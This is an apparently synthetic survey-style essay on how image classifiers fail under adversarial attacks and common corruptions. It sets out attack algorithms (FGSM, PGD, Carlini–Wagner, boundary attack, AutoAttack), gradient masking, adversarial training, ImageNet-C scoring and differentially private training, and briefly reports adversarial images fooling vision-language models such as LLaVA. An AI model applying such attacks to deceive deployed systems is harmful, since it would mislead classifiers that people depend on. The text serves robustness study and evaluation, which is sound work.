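# Adversarial Examples and Common Corruptions as Tests of Brittleness in Gradient-Trained Networks

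## What the two tests measure and what standard training is

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. The most accurate classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers fit these weights to a large set of labelled pictures. The network then usually labels most new photographs of the same kind correctly. But it may fail on an adversarial example, which is a picture that someone has altered very slightly to cause an error. It also tends to lose accuracy on photographs that are blurred, dark or noisy, and researchers call this ordinary damage a common corruption.

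Both failures have given neural networks a reputation for brittleness. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, defines brittle systems as those that perform well within some bounds and fail easily beyond them, but doubts that networks fit this definition neatly. When Lohn degraded a thousand photographs in ten ways at ten strengths, the accuracy of five networks mostly declined gradually. A looser definition avoids this dispute by calling a network brittle if it loses much of its accuracy, suddenly or gradually, under changes that don't affect the correct label.

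A separate line of research changes the training procedure so that the finished network reveals little about any single training picture. The change affects every training step, so it could also affect how the network fails.

### Standard training and the ordinary test

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel is a list x of 150,528 numbers, and y is its correct label. The network turns x into one score per category, and its answer f(x) is the category that scores highest. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly a network with weights θ does on one labelled picture. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and 2.3 when it is 10%.

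The goal of training, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set it out, is a low average loss over the whole distribution from which pictures and labels come. Nobody can compute that average, so engineers minimise the average over the training set instead, and their main tool is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step takes a small random batch of m training pictures. For each picture i it computes a gradient gᵢ, a list with one entry per weight, which gives the direction in which the loss on that picture rises fastest. The step then moves the weights the opposite way:

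θ ← θ − (η/m) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₘ)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step, and a training run repeats the step many thousands of times. Standard training means this procedure or a close variant of it, with nothing added to make the network robust or private. (Most recipes also crop and mirror the pictures at random, a routine that nobody counts as a robustness measure.)

Engineers then check the network on a test set of pictures that were not used in training. The share it gets right is its clean accuracy. As Lohn points out, the test and training pictures almost always come from a random split of the same pool. Clean accuracy therefore estimates the probability of a correct answer on a new picture drawn from that pool. With ten thousand test pictures, the standard error is at most half a percentage point. A larger test set would reduce that error, but it would still give the same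 score to two networks that agree on every picture the pool is likely to produce and disagree on all others. To measure how a network handles foggy pictures or pictures altered by an adversary, engineers have to make such pictures and test the network on them.

### A worst case and an average case

Much of this research uses ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in a thousand categories, one of which is goldfinch. The file for a goldfinch photograph stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. An attacker with a perturbation radius of r = 4/255 may raise or lower each colour value by at most four of the 255 steps, about 1.6% of the range from darkest to brightest. A value of 128 can end up anywhere from 124 to 132. The altered picture looks the same to a person.

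The attacker also knows the network's weights, and uses them to search the permitted alterations for one that makes the network answer something other than "goldfinch". Write v for the alteration, again a list of 150,528 numbers. The search is an attempt to solve

maximise L(θ, x + v, y) over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ r

and any x + v within the limit that the network misclassifies is an adversarial example. The bars stand for a measure of size, and two measures dominate. The l-infinity size of v is the largest change to any single colour value, which is the measure in the goldfinch case. The l2 size is the straight-line distance between the two pictures: the square root of the sum of the squared changes. (Papers on adversarial examples usually write the radius as ε, a letter that privacy research needs for something else.)

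The measures permit different attacks. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust networks, fixes r at 8/255 for l-infinity and at 0.5 for l2 on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten categories, each with 3,072 colour values. Under the l2 limit, an attacker can shift every value by a little over two brightness steps, or a single value by half the full range. The l-infinity limit forbids the second attack but allows a shift of eight steps in every value.

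Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network classifies correctly under every alteration within r. Computing it exactly is intractable in general, so researchers run the strongest attacks they have and count the pictures that the network still classifies correctly. Because an attack can miss an adversarial example, the published figure is an upper bound on the true one.

For the other test, leave the attacker out and put fog on the goldfinch. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of damage, each at five severities, to ImageNet's validation pictures. The kinds fall under noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts, and most have a physical counterpart: Gaussian noise resembles a photograph taken in poor light, motion blur a moving camera. The fog program draws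 a fresh cloud for every picture, but it never consults the network. If c stands for a corruption drawn from a set C, corruption robustness is an average:

average over c in C of the probability that f(c(x)) = y

The definition weights each corruption by how often it occurs in the world, but the benchmark weights its 15 kinds equally. Its score can therefore be used to compare networks, but not to predict their error rates in the field. Hendrycks and Dietterich also ask that nobody train on the benchmark's corruptions, since it is meant to test how a network handles corruptions it was not trained on.

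Average and worst-case performance can differ greatly even on a single picture. The network may classify the goldfinch correctly under every random alteration of size 4/255 we try, yet misclassify it under one carefully chosen alteration of the same size. Croce and colleagues list results on both tests for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50. It correctly classified 76.52% of clean ImageNet pictures, 38.12% of visibly corrupted ones, and 0.0% under invisible attacks at r = 4/255. The last two figures are not directly comparable, because the corruption figure averages over 75 fixed settings, while the attack figure uses the worst result the attacks could find for each picture.

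### In what sense the inputs are out-of-distribution

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different distribution than the training data. Corrupted test sets fit this definition well. Foggy pictures of goldfinches, for example, form a new population with stable properties, and anyone can download the set and run any network on it. Statisticians call this a covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of the inputs changes while the relation between an input and its label stays the same.

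Whether a given set is OOD depends on what the network trained on. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that ImageNet-C has largely stopped being OOD for networks trained on pictures gathered from the web, because the web is full of blurred, noisy and heavily compressed photographs. They searched LAION-400M, a collection of web pictures, and easily found some that resemble ImageNet-C's corruptions. On a standard measure of distance between sets of image features, the web pictures were about 40 from ImageNet-C and about 70 from the paper's new benchmark of six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding the picture as a mosaic of other pictures. A high score on ImageNet-C can thus mean either that a network generalises to new conditions or only that it has already trained on those conditions. On the new distortions, the best networks matched or beat the best of 19 human volunteers,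 whereas older studies of corrupted images had found people far ahead.

Adversarial examples are OOD in a less obvious sense, since each lies within a distance r of an ordinary photograph. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, note that such inputs may have probability zero under the distribution that supplies the training and test pictures. If so, no ordinary test set of any size would contain one. Lohn classes adversarial examples as a special case of OOD inputs, which is reasonable, but their distribution also depends on the network being attacked. An attacker builds each example from the weights of a particular model, and retraining the model changes which alterations succeed. An adversarial test set therefore has to be made anew for every network under test, unlike a corrupted test set, which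 is fixed in advance.

### The assumption about labels

Both tests count an answer as wrong when it differs from the original label, so both assume that the change to the image does not alter the correct label. With fog or blur, this assumption holds until the distortion hides the object. Li and colleagues set the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or a reference network could do no better than guess, so a network's errors at that level are weak evidence of brittleness.

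The adversarial test assumes that changes within radius r leave the right answer the same, which can be false if r is too large. Distance between pictures is only a rough measure of difference in meaning. Tramèr and colleagues show that replacing a goldfinch in an ImageNet picture with a pineapple can be a change of exactly the same l2 size as adding random noise to the picture. They then tested the assumption on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where researchers had reported robustness at l-infinity radii as large as 0.4, or 102 brightness steps. At that radius, they could alter digits by hand so that people read a different digit in 88% of cases. One network had a mathematical proof that 87% of its test answers were correct and would not change within the radius. It agreed with people on only 12% of the hand-altered digits because it kept its original answer, as proved, when the right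 answer had changed.

At the radii commonly used for photographs, the problem is smaller. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their most robust CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 and asked people to label the pictures that fooled it. From this small study they estimate that about 10% of attacked pictures no longer fit their label, so people would score around 90% on the same test. Attacks on a robust network also tend to mislead people more than attacks on an ordinary network do. An error of ten points matters a good deal in comparisons of the leading defences, but it cannot explain a robust accuracy of zero.

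### Private training

Differential privacy is a guarantee about a randomised procedure that takes a dataset and returns a result. In machine learning the procedure, A, is training, and the result is a set of weights. Call two training sets T and T′ neighbours if one equals the other with a single example added or removed. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private, in the definition that Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, give, if for all neighbours T and T′ and every set S of possible trained models

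P(A(T) ∈ S) ≤ exp(ε) · P(A(T′) ∈ S) + δ

Suppose S contains the models that would lead an eavesdropper to think your photograph was in the training set, and suppose training without your photograph yields such a model 1% of the time. With ε = 1, training with it can yield one at most 2.7% of the time, plus δ. A smaller budget ε gives more privacy, and at ε = 0 the result could not depend on the data at all. The slack δ allows for rare outcomes where the first term fails, and the usual advice is to keep it far below one divided by the number of training examples. Researchers working on deep networks commonly accept budgets up to ε = 10, where the multiplier is about 22,000 and the inequality permits almost anything in the photograph example. Ponomareva and colleagues nonetheless hold that even a weak guarantee is worth having.

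The standard way to obtain the guarantee for a neural network, according to the survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), is differentially private SGD, or DP-SGD. It keeps the SGD update and makes two changes to it. In the notation above, and following the statement of the algorithm in *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), the step becomes

θ ← θ − (η/m) · (ḡ₁ + ḡ₂ + … + ḡₘ + z)

where ḡᵢ = gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖₂) and z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC in every coordinate.

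The first change is clipping. If a picture's gradient is longer than C, the algorithm shortens it to length C and keeps its direction; shorter gradients are left unchanged. With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size. Without this cap, a single unusual picture could push the weights arbitrarily far, and no fixed amount of noise would hide its effect. The second change is to add noise in proportion to C. *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets, 2020) used C = 1 and a noise multiplier σ of 1.3. The noise on each weight then had a standard deviation of 1.3, while one picture's gradient could have a length of at most 1 across all the weights. Each training step weakens the privacy guarantee, so the final ε depends on the noise level, the number of steps and the fraction of the data in each batch.

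This noise is added to the gradients during training, not to the pictures, so it is unrelated to the Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. The guarantee also covers only changes to the training data. T and T′ differ by one training example, and the inequality bounds how much that difference can affect the trained model. It does not bound the effect of changing a test picture.

With these definitions, we can ask three questions. The first is how much accuracy ordinarily trained networks lose to attacks and to corruptions when the measurements are sound. The second is why SGD, which only lowers the loss on ordinary pictures, settles on weights that fail on pictures so close to those. The third is whether the clipping and noise used in private training make these failures worse, milder, or leave them unchanged. Tursynbek and colleagues started by observing that the effect of private training on robustness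 was unclear, and they thought it could plausibly go either way.

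## Measuring failure under attack

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that they could make an accurate image classifier mislabel almost any picture by changing it too slightly for people to see. They used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. Other networks often mislabelled the altered pictures too, even when they had been trained on different data, so the flaw was not specific to one set of weights. Random noise of similar size caused far fewer errors.

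Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy argued in 2014 that a purely linear classifier has the same weakness if its input has enough dimensions. If so, the weakness does not require the non-linear way a deep network combines its inputs, which had seemed an obvious cause.

### The linear argument

Take a classifier that multiplies each of the n colour values by a weight, adds up the products, and answers "goldfinch" if the total is positive:

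score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

An attacker with perturbation radius r lowers every colour value that has a positive weight by r, and raises every value that has a negative weight by r. Each change reduces the score by r times the size of the weight, and the reductions add up:

fall in score = r · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

An ImageNet picture has 150,528 values. If the weights have an average size of 0.01, their sizes sum to about 1,505, and an attack with r = 4/255 lowers the score by about 23.6. In a classifier whose score is the logarithm of the odds, this divides the odds of "goldfinch" by roughly 18 billion. If a coin toss decides the direction of each change instead, most of the changes cancel. The typical shift is then r times the square root of the sum of the squared weights, or about 0.06 if all weights have the same size. The attacker's shift is larger by a factor of √n, here 388,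 so a test with random noise is a poor way to predict the effect of an attack.

The sizes of these shifts depend on the assumed weights. Engineers usually start a network with smaller weights when it has more inputs, to keep the scores moderate. With weights of size 1/√n, or about 0.0026, the attacker shifts the score by 6.1 and the coin tosses shift it by 0.016, so the ratio is still 388. This linear example shows that the failure doesn't require non-linearity. Real networks are non-linear, however, and the example doesn't establish how much of their failure has the same cause.

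### From one gradient to an ensemble of attacks

The linear argument also supplies an attack. For a small alteration v, the loss of a smooth network is approximately

L(θ, x + v, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + v · ∇ₓL(θ, x, y)

where ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. Training uses a gradient with one entry per weight, whereas this one has one entry per colour value. Because the approximation is linear in v, the best choice under an l-infinity limit is again to move every value by the full r, in whichever direction raises the loss:

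v = r · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs only one gradient, so it takes about as much computation as training on the picture once. No attack within r does better on the linear classifier. On a real network, the gradient changes as the picture changes, so a single full-sized step may cause no error even when a nearby alteration would.

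Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues made the standard attack in 2017, deals with this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each:

v ← clip(v + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + v, y)), −r, r)

The attacker starts from v = 0 or from a random alteration within the limit. The clip operation resets any entry of v above r to r and any entry below −r to −r, and a further clip keeps the colours between black and full brightness. With r = 4/255 and a step size α of 1/255, a colour value of 128 may rise to 129 and then 130, and turn back if the gradient changes sign, but it always stays between 124 and 132. Under an l2 limit, the attacker instead shortens v to length r whenever it gets longer. The attack succeeds if any run finds an adversarial example, so several runs from different starting points improve the odds.

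Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner turned the problem round in an attack they published in 2017. They looked for the smallest alteration that causes an error, with no radius set in advance. If z_k is the network's score for category k on the altered picture, they minimise

‖v‖₂² + c · max(z_y − max over k ≠ y of z_k, 0)

The first term keeps the alteration small. The second is positive as long as the correct label has the highest score. The attacker searches for the value of c that gives the smallest successful v. The main change is the use of raw scores instead of the cross-entropy loss. A defence called defensive distillation had produced networks with scores so extreme that the computed probability of the correct label rounded to 1 and the gradient of the loss rounded to 0. FGSM and PGD then had no direction to follow. The difference between two raw scores still had a usable gradient, so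 the defence failed. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of how researchers evaluate robustness, dates the arms race between attacks and defences from this result.

All of these attacks need the network's weights, but the boundary attack, by Wieland Brendel, Jonas Rauber and Matthias Bethge, needs only its final answers. To attack the goldfinch picture, the attacker starts from another picture that the network labels differently, such as random noise. In each round, the attacker tries a small random sideways move followed by a small move towards the goldfinch. If the network's answer is still wrong, the attacker keeps the new picture, and otherwise discards it. The picture moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers and ends up close to the original. This can take many thousands of queries per picture, so the attack is a poor choice when gradients are available and work. It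 is still useful as a check, because a defence that only spoils the gradients doesn't affect it.

Attacks with settings to choose, such as the step size or the number of steps, leave room for error, since a researcher who has just built a defence has little incentive to tune the attack well. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein designed AutoAttack in 2020 to remove those choices. As Croce and colleagues describe it, four attacks run in a fixed order:

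1. PGD with automatic step sizes and the cross-entropy loss.
2. The same attack with a loss based on the gap between scores, divided so that multiplying all scores by a constant has no effect. This deals with the extreme scores of defensive distillation.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest successful alteration, as Carlini and Wagner did.
4. Square Attack, which changes random square patches and keeps those that bring the network closer to an error. It uses scores but no gradients.

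AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, trying each one only on pictures for which the earlier ones failed, and a picture counts as robust if all four fail. On networks with informative gradients, it lowers accuracy moderately further than plain PGD does. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy under both methods for four robust ImageNet networks, on the same 1,000 pictures at r = 4/255. A ResNet-101 had 46.5% accuracy after 100 steps of PGD and 42.2% under AutoAttack, while a Swin-L, the best of the four, had 63.9% and 62.3%.

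### Why a failed attack proves little

At r = 4/255, each of the 150,528 colour values has nine whole-number settings, which makes too many combinations to try them all. Croce and colleagues note that solving the problem exactly is NP-hard even for networks with one layer. Any attack may therefore miss adversarial examples, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value.

Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, and mathematical proofs give a lower bound. One small network on RobustBench has a proved robust accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10 at r = 8/255 and scores 32.64% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 points. But its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. Croce and colleagues warn that the proved bound is often far too low to be informative for networks that weren't trained with such proofs in mind.

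The gap between measured and true robustness is largest under gradient masking, when the gradients no longer guide attacks towards adversarial examples. *REGroup* (2020), which proposes a defence, lists three ways a defence can cause this, on purpose or by accident: it can shrink the gradients almost to zero, remove them, or add randomness to them. For example, rounding every colour to one of a few levels makes the output flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays where it started. Carlini and colleagues explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that this does not protect the model, because there may be just as many adversarial examples as before even though the attack fails.

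Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that gradient masking was common. They found that it explained the apparent strength of seven defences from one major conference, and they broke six of these fully and one in part. They also listed signs of masking. One is that a single-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step attack, which shouldn't happen if the gradients are informative, because the smaller steps follow the loss more closely. Another is that an attack still fails on some pictures when its radius is very large. With r = 0.5 an attacker can turn any picture plain grey, so *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats any accuracy above 0% at that radius as a sign of masking. It found signs of masking in networks trained against single-step attacks at 16/255, and in two published defences, Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter. Both defences now have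 robust accuracies of about 36% on RobustBench.

A third sign is that an attack without gradients outperforms those that use them. Croce and colleagues saw this when they tested a defence called k-Winners-Take-All. After the gradient attacks, Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered accuracy by more than ten further points, to 18.50%. They then ran Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.40%. Other researchers designed an attack specifically for this defence and reduced the accuracy of a different network using it to 0.16%.

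Carlini and colleagues regard such adaptive attacks, which exploit knowledge of how a particular defence works, as the most important part of any evaluation. A recent case on RobustBench supports this view. *MeanSparse* (2024) describes an operation for networks that have already undergone robust training, which suppresses small deviations of the internal features from their averages. Under AutoAttack, this raised the accuracy of the best CIFAR-10 network of the time from 73.71% to 75.28%. *MeanSparse* also reports an adaptive attack on a smaller network, under which a significant gain remained. RobustBench then tested an attack that replaces the operation with a smooth stand-in when it computes gradients, and accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below that of the unmodified network. This stronger attack also removed the whole apparent gain in the other two cases. A second CIFAR-10 network fell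 from 72.08% to 68.94%, against 71.07% unmodified, and a network for CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred categories, fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, against 42.66% unmodified.

Such errors have inflated many published robustness figures. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published defences without random components and, according to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but one case. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 defences and 30 points for eight. Most of the published figures were therefore too high by 10 points or less, but a sizeable minority were too inflated to be useful. RobustBench now lists three defences from 2019 and 2020 with robust accuracies of 0.28%, 0.26% and 0.00%.

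AutoAttack can also miss weaknesses. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes networks with a small extra module in front that resisted gradient attacks only through masking. Gradient-free attacks could still beat them, until the experimenters combined several such networks and chose among them at random. AutoAttack's version for randomised networks contains only gradient attacks, so it was of little use against these combinations. RobustBench avoids the problem by excluding networks that are random, have mostly zero gradients or solve an optimisation problem for every image. Defences outside those rules have fared badly. One popular defence added noise to each incoming image and used an image generator to remove it, in the hope of removing the attack as well. According to Talluri, Kassis and colleagues (2025) corrected how earlier evaluations computed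 gradients through the generator and sampled its randomness, and the apparent robustness then collapsed.

However, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that an attack with a different mathematical basis gave almost the same results as AutoAttack on the top RobustBench networks. This is some reassurance that the leading figures are reliable, though Talluri mentions another attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. The reliability of attacks is hardly an issue for networks with no robustness training, but it matters a good deal for privately trained networks, where researchers have also found signs of masking.

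### Standard training under attack

Masking can make measured robust accuracy too high but never too low. A measurement of zero is therefore exact, because the attack has found an adversarial example for every picture that the network had classified correctly. Networks with standard training routinely score zero. The ordinary ResNet-50 that correctly classified 76.52% of clean ImageNet pictures had zero robust accuracy at r = 4/255. On CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists an ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10 with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0% at r = 8/255.

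Models that answer questions about pictures in words also fail under attack. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions of LLaVA, an open model that combines an image network with a language model. On four tests of captioning and question answering, the version without robustness training averaged 1.0 under attack, while a version with extensive training against attacks averaged 61.5. Letting a model reason for longer before it answers doesn't make up for the weakness. Pictures made to attack other models fooled o1-v, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, 46% of the time, and 39% of the time at the longest reasoning setting.

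Ordinary networks do become more robust with scale in a looser sense. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 networks whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures. It measured how often a change made a network misclassify a picture it had got right. This rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training data, from about 36% for the smallest training sets to 23% for the largest. It fell by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in network size. Networks with more data also tended to be larger (correlation 0.59), so the two effects overlap and can't simply be added.

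But Zimmerli and colleagues used changes that anyone can make without access to the network, such as patterned masks, artistic renderings and the corruptions of ImageNet-C. They didn't limit the size of these changes or search for the worst change within r. The decline could have occurred even if every ordinarily trained network in the study had a robust accuracy of zero.

### Adversarial training

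The most successful defence is to train on attacked pictures. Standard training minimises the average loss on the pictures as they are. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, minimises the average of the worst loss within the radius:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖v‖ ≤ r of L(θ, x + v, y) ]

Each training step first runs PGD on every picture in the batch, using the current weights. It then updates the weights by SGD, with the altered pictures in place of the originals and the labels unchanged. The attacks have to be recomputed at every step because each update changes which alterations work. PGD with k steps needs k extra gradients, so even the three-step version used to train the four ImageNet networks in the study by Reznik and colleagues takes about four times as much computation per update as standard training. *Revisiting Adversarial Training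 at Scale* (Wang, 2024) identifies this added computation as the main obstacle to training larger robust networks. A single-step attack needs less computation but is risky, since training may produce a network that masks its gradients instead of a robust one.

Unlike most of its rivals, the method has held up under re-evaluation. On CIFAR-10 at r = 8/255, the original network of Mądry and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 87.14% and a robust accuracy of 44.04% under AutoAttack. Later gains came largely from more data and bigger networks. In 2020 Gowal and colleagues trained the same large architecture with and without additional images. The extra data raised robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87% and clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10%. By 2023 the record for robust accuracy was 71.07%, set by a network trained with 50 million generated images.

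In April 2026 the largest network from Bartoldson and colleagues led the CIFAR-10 list, with a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. It was trained on 300 million generated pictures in addition to the 50,000 original ones. A smaller network from the same project, trained with as many generated pictures, reached a robust accuracy of 71.59%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked the larger network first in June. Both networks date from 2024, as do the newest entries on the list. Robustness research may have slowed or moved to other problems, and someone may have trained a better network without submitting it, but the list shows no sign of the pace of progress seen on other benchmarks since then.

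CIFAR-100 and ImageNet are harder. The best CIFAR-100 network, from 2023, has 42.66% robust accuracy at r = 8/255 and 75.22% clean accuracy. For ImageNet at r = 4/255, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a best AutoAttack accuracy of 62.12%, from a network with 78.80% clean accuracy. That network uses the MeanSparse operation. AutoAttack overstated the robustness of MeanSparse by two to three points on the CIFAR datasets, so the ImageNet figure may also be somewhat too high.

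An average also doesn't show which pictures fail. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, took the 1% of CIFAR-10 training pictures that seemed easiest to attack and gave each a plausible wrong label. They then trained a network on the whole set using Mądry and colleagues' method. Where the network had learned the wrong label, they searched within 8/255 for a change that would restore the right one, and found it in 91.10% of cases. Ordinary attacks on ordinary pictures succeeded in 36.82% of cases. The comparison is lopsided, since the chosen pictures were unusually vulnerable from the start and the search pushed towards the answer that the rest of the data supports. Still, the network clearly resists attacks much better on some pictures than on others, and a user with unusual pictures can't rely on the average.

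### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report the clean accuracy of the new network without that of an ordinary one. Bunzel supplied the missing comparison for 186 networks from RobustBench in July 2026. Against the best ordinary classifier on each dataset the average loss is between 7.7 and 29.5 percentage points, but those classifiers often have other designs and vastly more training data. A better estimate of the price comes from ordinary networks of exactly the same design, which Bunzel could find for 90 of the 186:

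| Test | Networks (exact matches) | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean clean accuracy lost, exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l2, r = 0.5 | 20 (9) | 91.79% | 76.36% | 4.04 points |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, r = 8/255 | 98 (41) | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.92 points |
| ImageNet, l-infinity, r = 4/255 | 30 (30) | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 points |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity, r = 8/255 | 38 (10) | 66.61% | 32.12% | 13.96 points |

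Even these figures probably understate how much accuracy networks lose on unaltered images when they are trained for robustness. Many of the robust networks trained on extra images that the ordinary ones didn't have. For ImageNet, Bunzel also took the ordinary networks' accuracies from an older training recipe, although a better one exists. The top robust CIFAR-10 network is only 1.1 points below the ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench, but it needed a much larger design and 300 million extra images. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier reaches 99.50%.

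One explanation for this loss of accuracy is that adversarial training keeps a network from using non-robust features, patterns that help predict the label on clean pictures but that a small alteration can reverse. The training protects mainly against small alterations of the kind it used, and its effects on robustness to noise, blur and fog are uneven.

### The human ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people would score only about 90% on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures. Their best network's robust accuracy is 26 points short of 100%. If the estimate is right, about ten of those points may be unattainable, and the other 16 or so are failures by human standards.

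Zimmerli and colleagues, summarising the same project, report that robust accuracy grows with network and dataset size but levels off near 90%. That plateau is a projection, since the best measured result is 73.71%, and the similarity between the two numbers could be partly luck. McDonald and colleagues, who include Bartoldson, conclude that scaling up current adversarial training is highly inefficient and that the field needs a different approach.

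The ceiling depends on the radius, dataset and network. An attacker can fool an ordinary network by adding what looks like faint static, and people still label the picture correctly. Static no longer works against a robust network, and the attack instead finds alterations that change the picture's content. McDonald and colleagues altered a picture of a football until a LLaVA model would call its shape a cube. The attack on the undefended version added a layer of noise and left the ball round, but the attack on the most robust version had to reshape the ball into something like a cube, which a person might well call a cube too.

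Robust networks still differ from people in how they classify images. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 pictures, each designed so that two robust ImageNet networks gave confident and opposite answers, and asked 60 people to choose between the two. Each of the four networks in the experiment matched people's answers about half the time, while the majority view of other people matched them about 86% of the time. The networks' average had to be 50%, because the two networks paired on each picture always disagreed and exactly one of them matched any given person. A fairer test used 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people on 67.3% of the answers, while people agreed with each other on 81.3%. The pictures were designed to be hard for networks of this type, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs.

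## Measuring failure under common corruptions

A corruption test uses the same corrupted images for every network. It involves no attack, so a weak search or gradient masking can't inflate measured robustness. It is harder to combine errors on many kinds of corruption into one score, and to determine whether the corruptions are still new to the network.

### Scoring a network on ImageNet-C

The noise family in ImageNet-C consists of Gaussian, shot and impulse noise. The blur family has defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur, and the weather family has snow, frost, fog and brightness. The digital family has contrast, elastic stretching of small regions, pixelation and JPEG compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich also made smaller versions of the benchmark. Of these, researchers most often use CIFAR-10-C, built from the CIFAR-10 test images, to test small networks.

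Researchers may not train on the benchmark's 15 corruptions, but they may crop and mirror pictures, add other distortions such as uniform noise, and tune their methods on four spare corruptions that come with the benchmark. The rule therefore allows training on distortions that closely resemble the 15, a gap that later proved important.

A plain average of the errors would give most weight to the corruptions that are hardest for everyone. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. Let E(c, s) be a network's error rate on corruption c at severity s, and A(c, s) that of AlexNet. The corruption error is

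CE(c) = [E(c, 1) + … + E(c, 5)] / [A(c, 1) + … + A(c, 5)]

and the mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values, in per cent. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. A second score, the relative mCE, uses only the errors that the corruption adds. If E₀ and A₀ are the two error rates on clean pictures, then

relative CE(c) = [average of E(c, s) over s − E₀] / [average of A(c, s) over s − A₀]

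The two scores can disagree, as they do for ResNet-50 on JPEG compression. AlexNet misclassifies 43.5% of clean pictures and, on average, 60.7% of compressed ones. ResNet-50 misclassifies 23.9% of clean pictures, and its CE of 77 implies an error of about 46.7% on compressed ones. Then

CE = 46.7 / 60.7 = 0.77
relative CE = (46.7 − 23.9) / (60.7 − 43.5) = 22.8 / 17.2 = 1.33

(The published figure, from unrounded errors, is 132%.) ResNet-50 makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on compressed pictures, yet compression costs it more accuracy.

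Over all 15 corruptions, ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7 and a relative mCE of 105.0. The published errors explain the difference. AlexNet's error averages 78.9% on corrupted images, 35 points above its error on clean ones, while ResNet-50's averages about 61.0%, an increase of 37 points. ResNet-50's 18-point lead on corrupted images is therefore roughly the same as its 20-point lead on clean ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that better accuracy accounted for most of the progress since AlexNet and that robustness itself had barely changed.

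This conclusion depends on subtracting the clean error, which penalizes accurate networks because they have more accuracy to lose. AlexNet's clean accuracy is only 56.5%, and it loses nearly all of that under impulse noise, where its error is 92.3%. If we instead divide the accuracy lost by the clean accuracy, corruption removes about 63% of AlexNet's accuracy and 49% of ResNet-50's, which looks like real progress.

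Some later designs improved on both scores. DenseNet-121 has a clean error of 25.6%, slightly higher than ResNet-50's, but a relative mCE of 92.8, and the large ResNeXt-101 reached 80.1. When Hendrycks and Dietterich ran a standard denoising program on every picture before classifying it, ResNet-50's mCE rose from 76.7 to 82.1, probably because the program also removed fine detail from pictures that had no noise.

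### MNIST-C and the corruption left out

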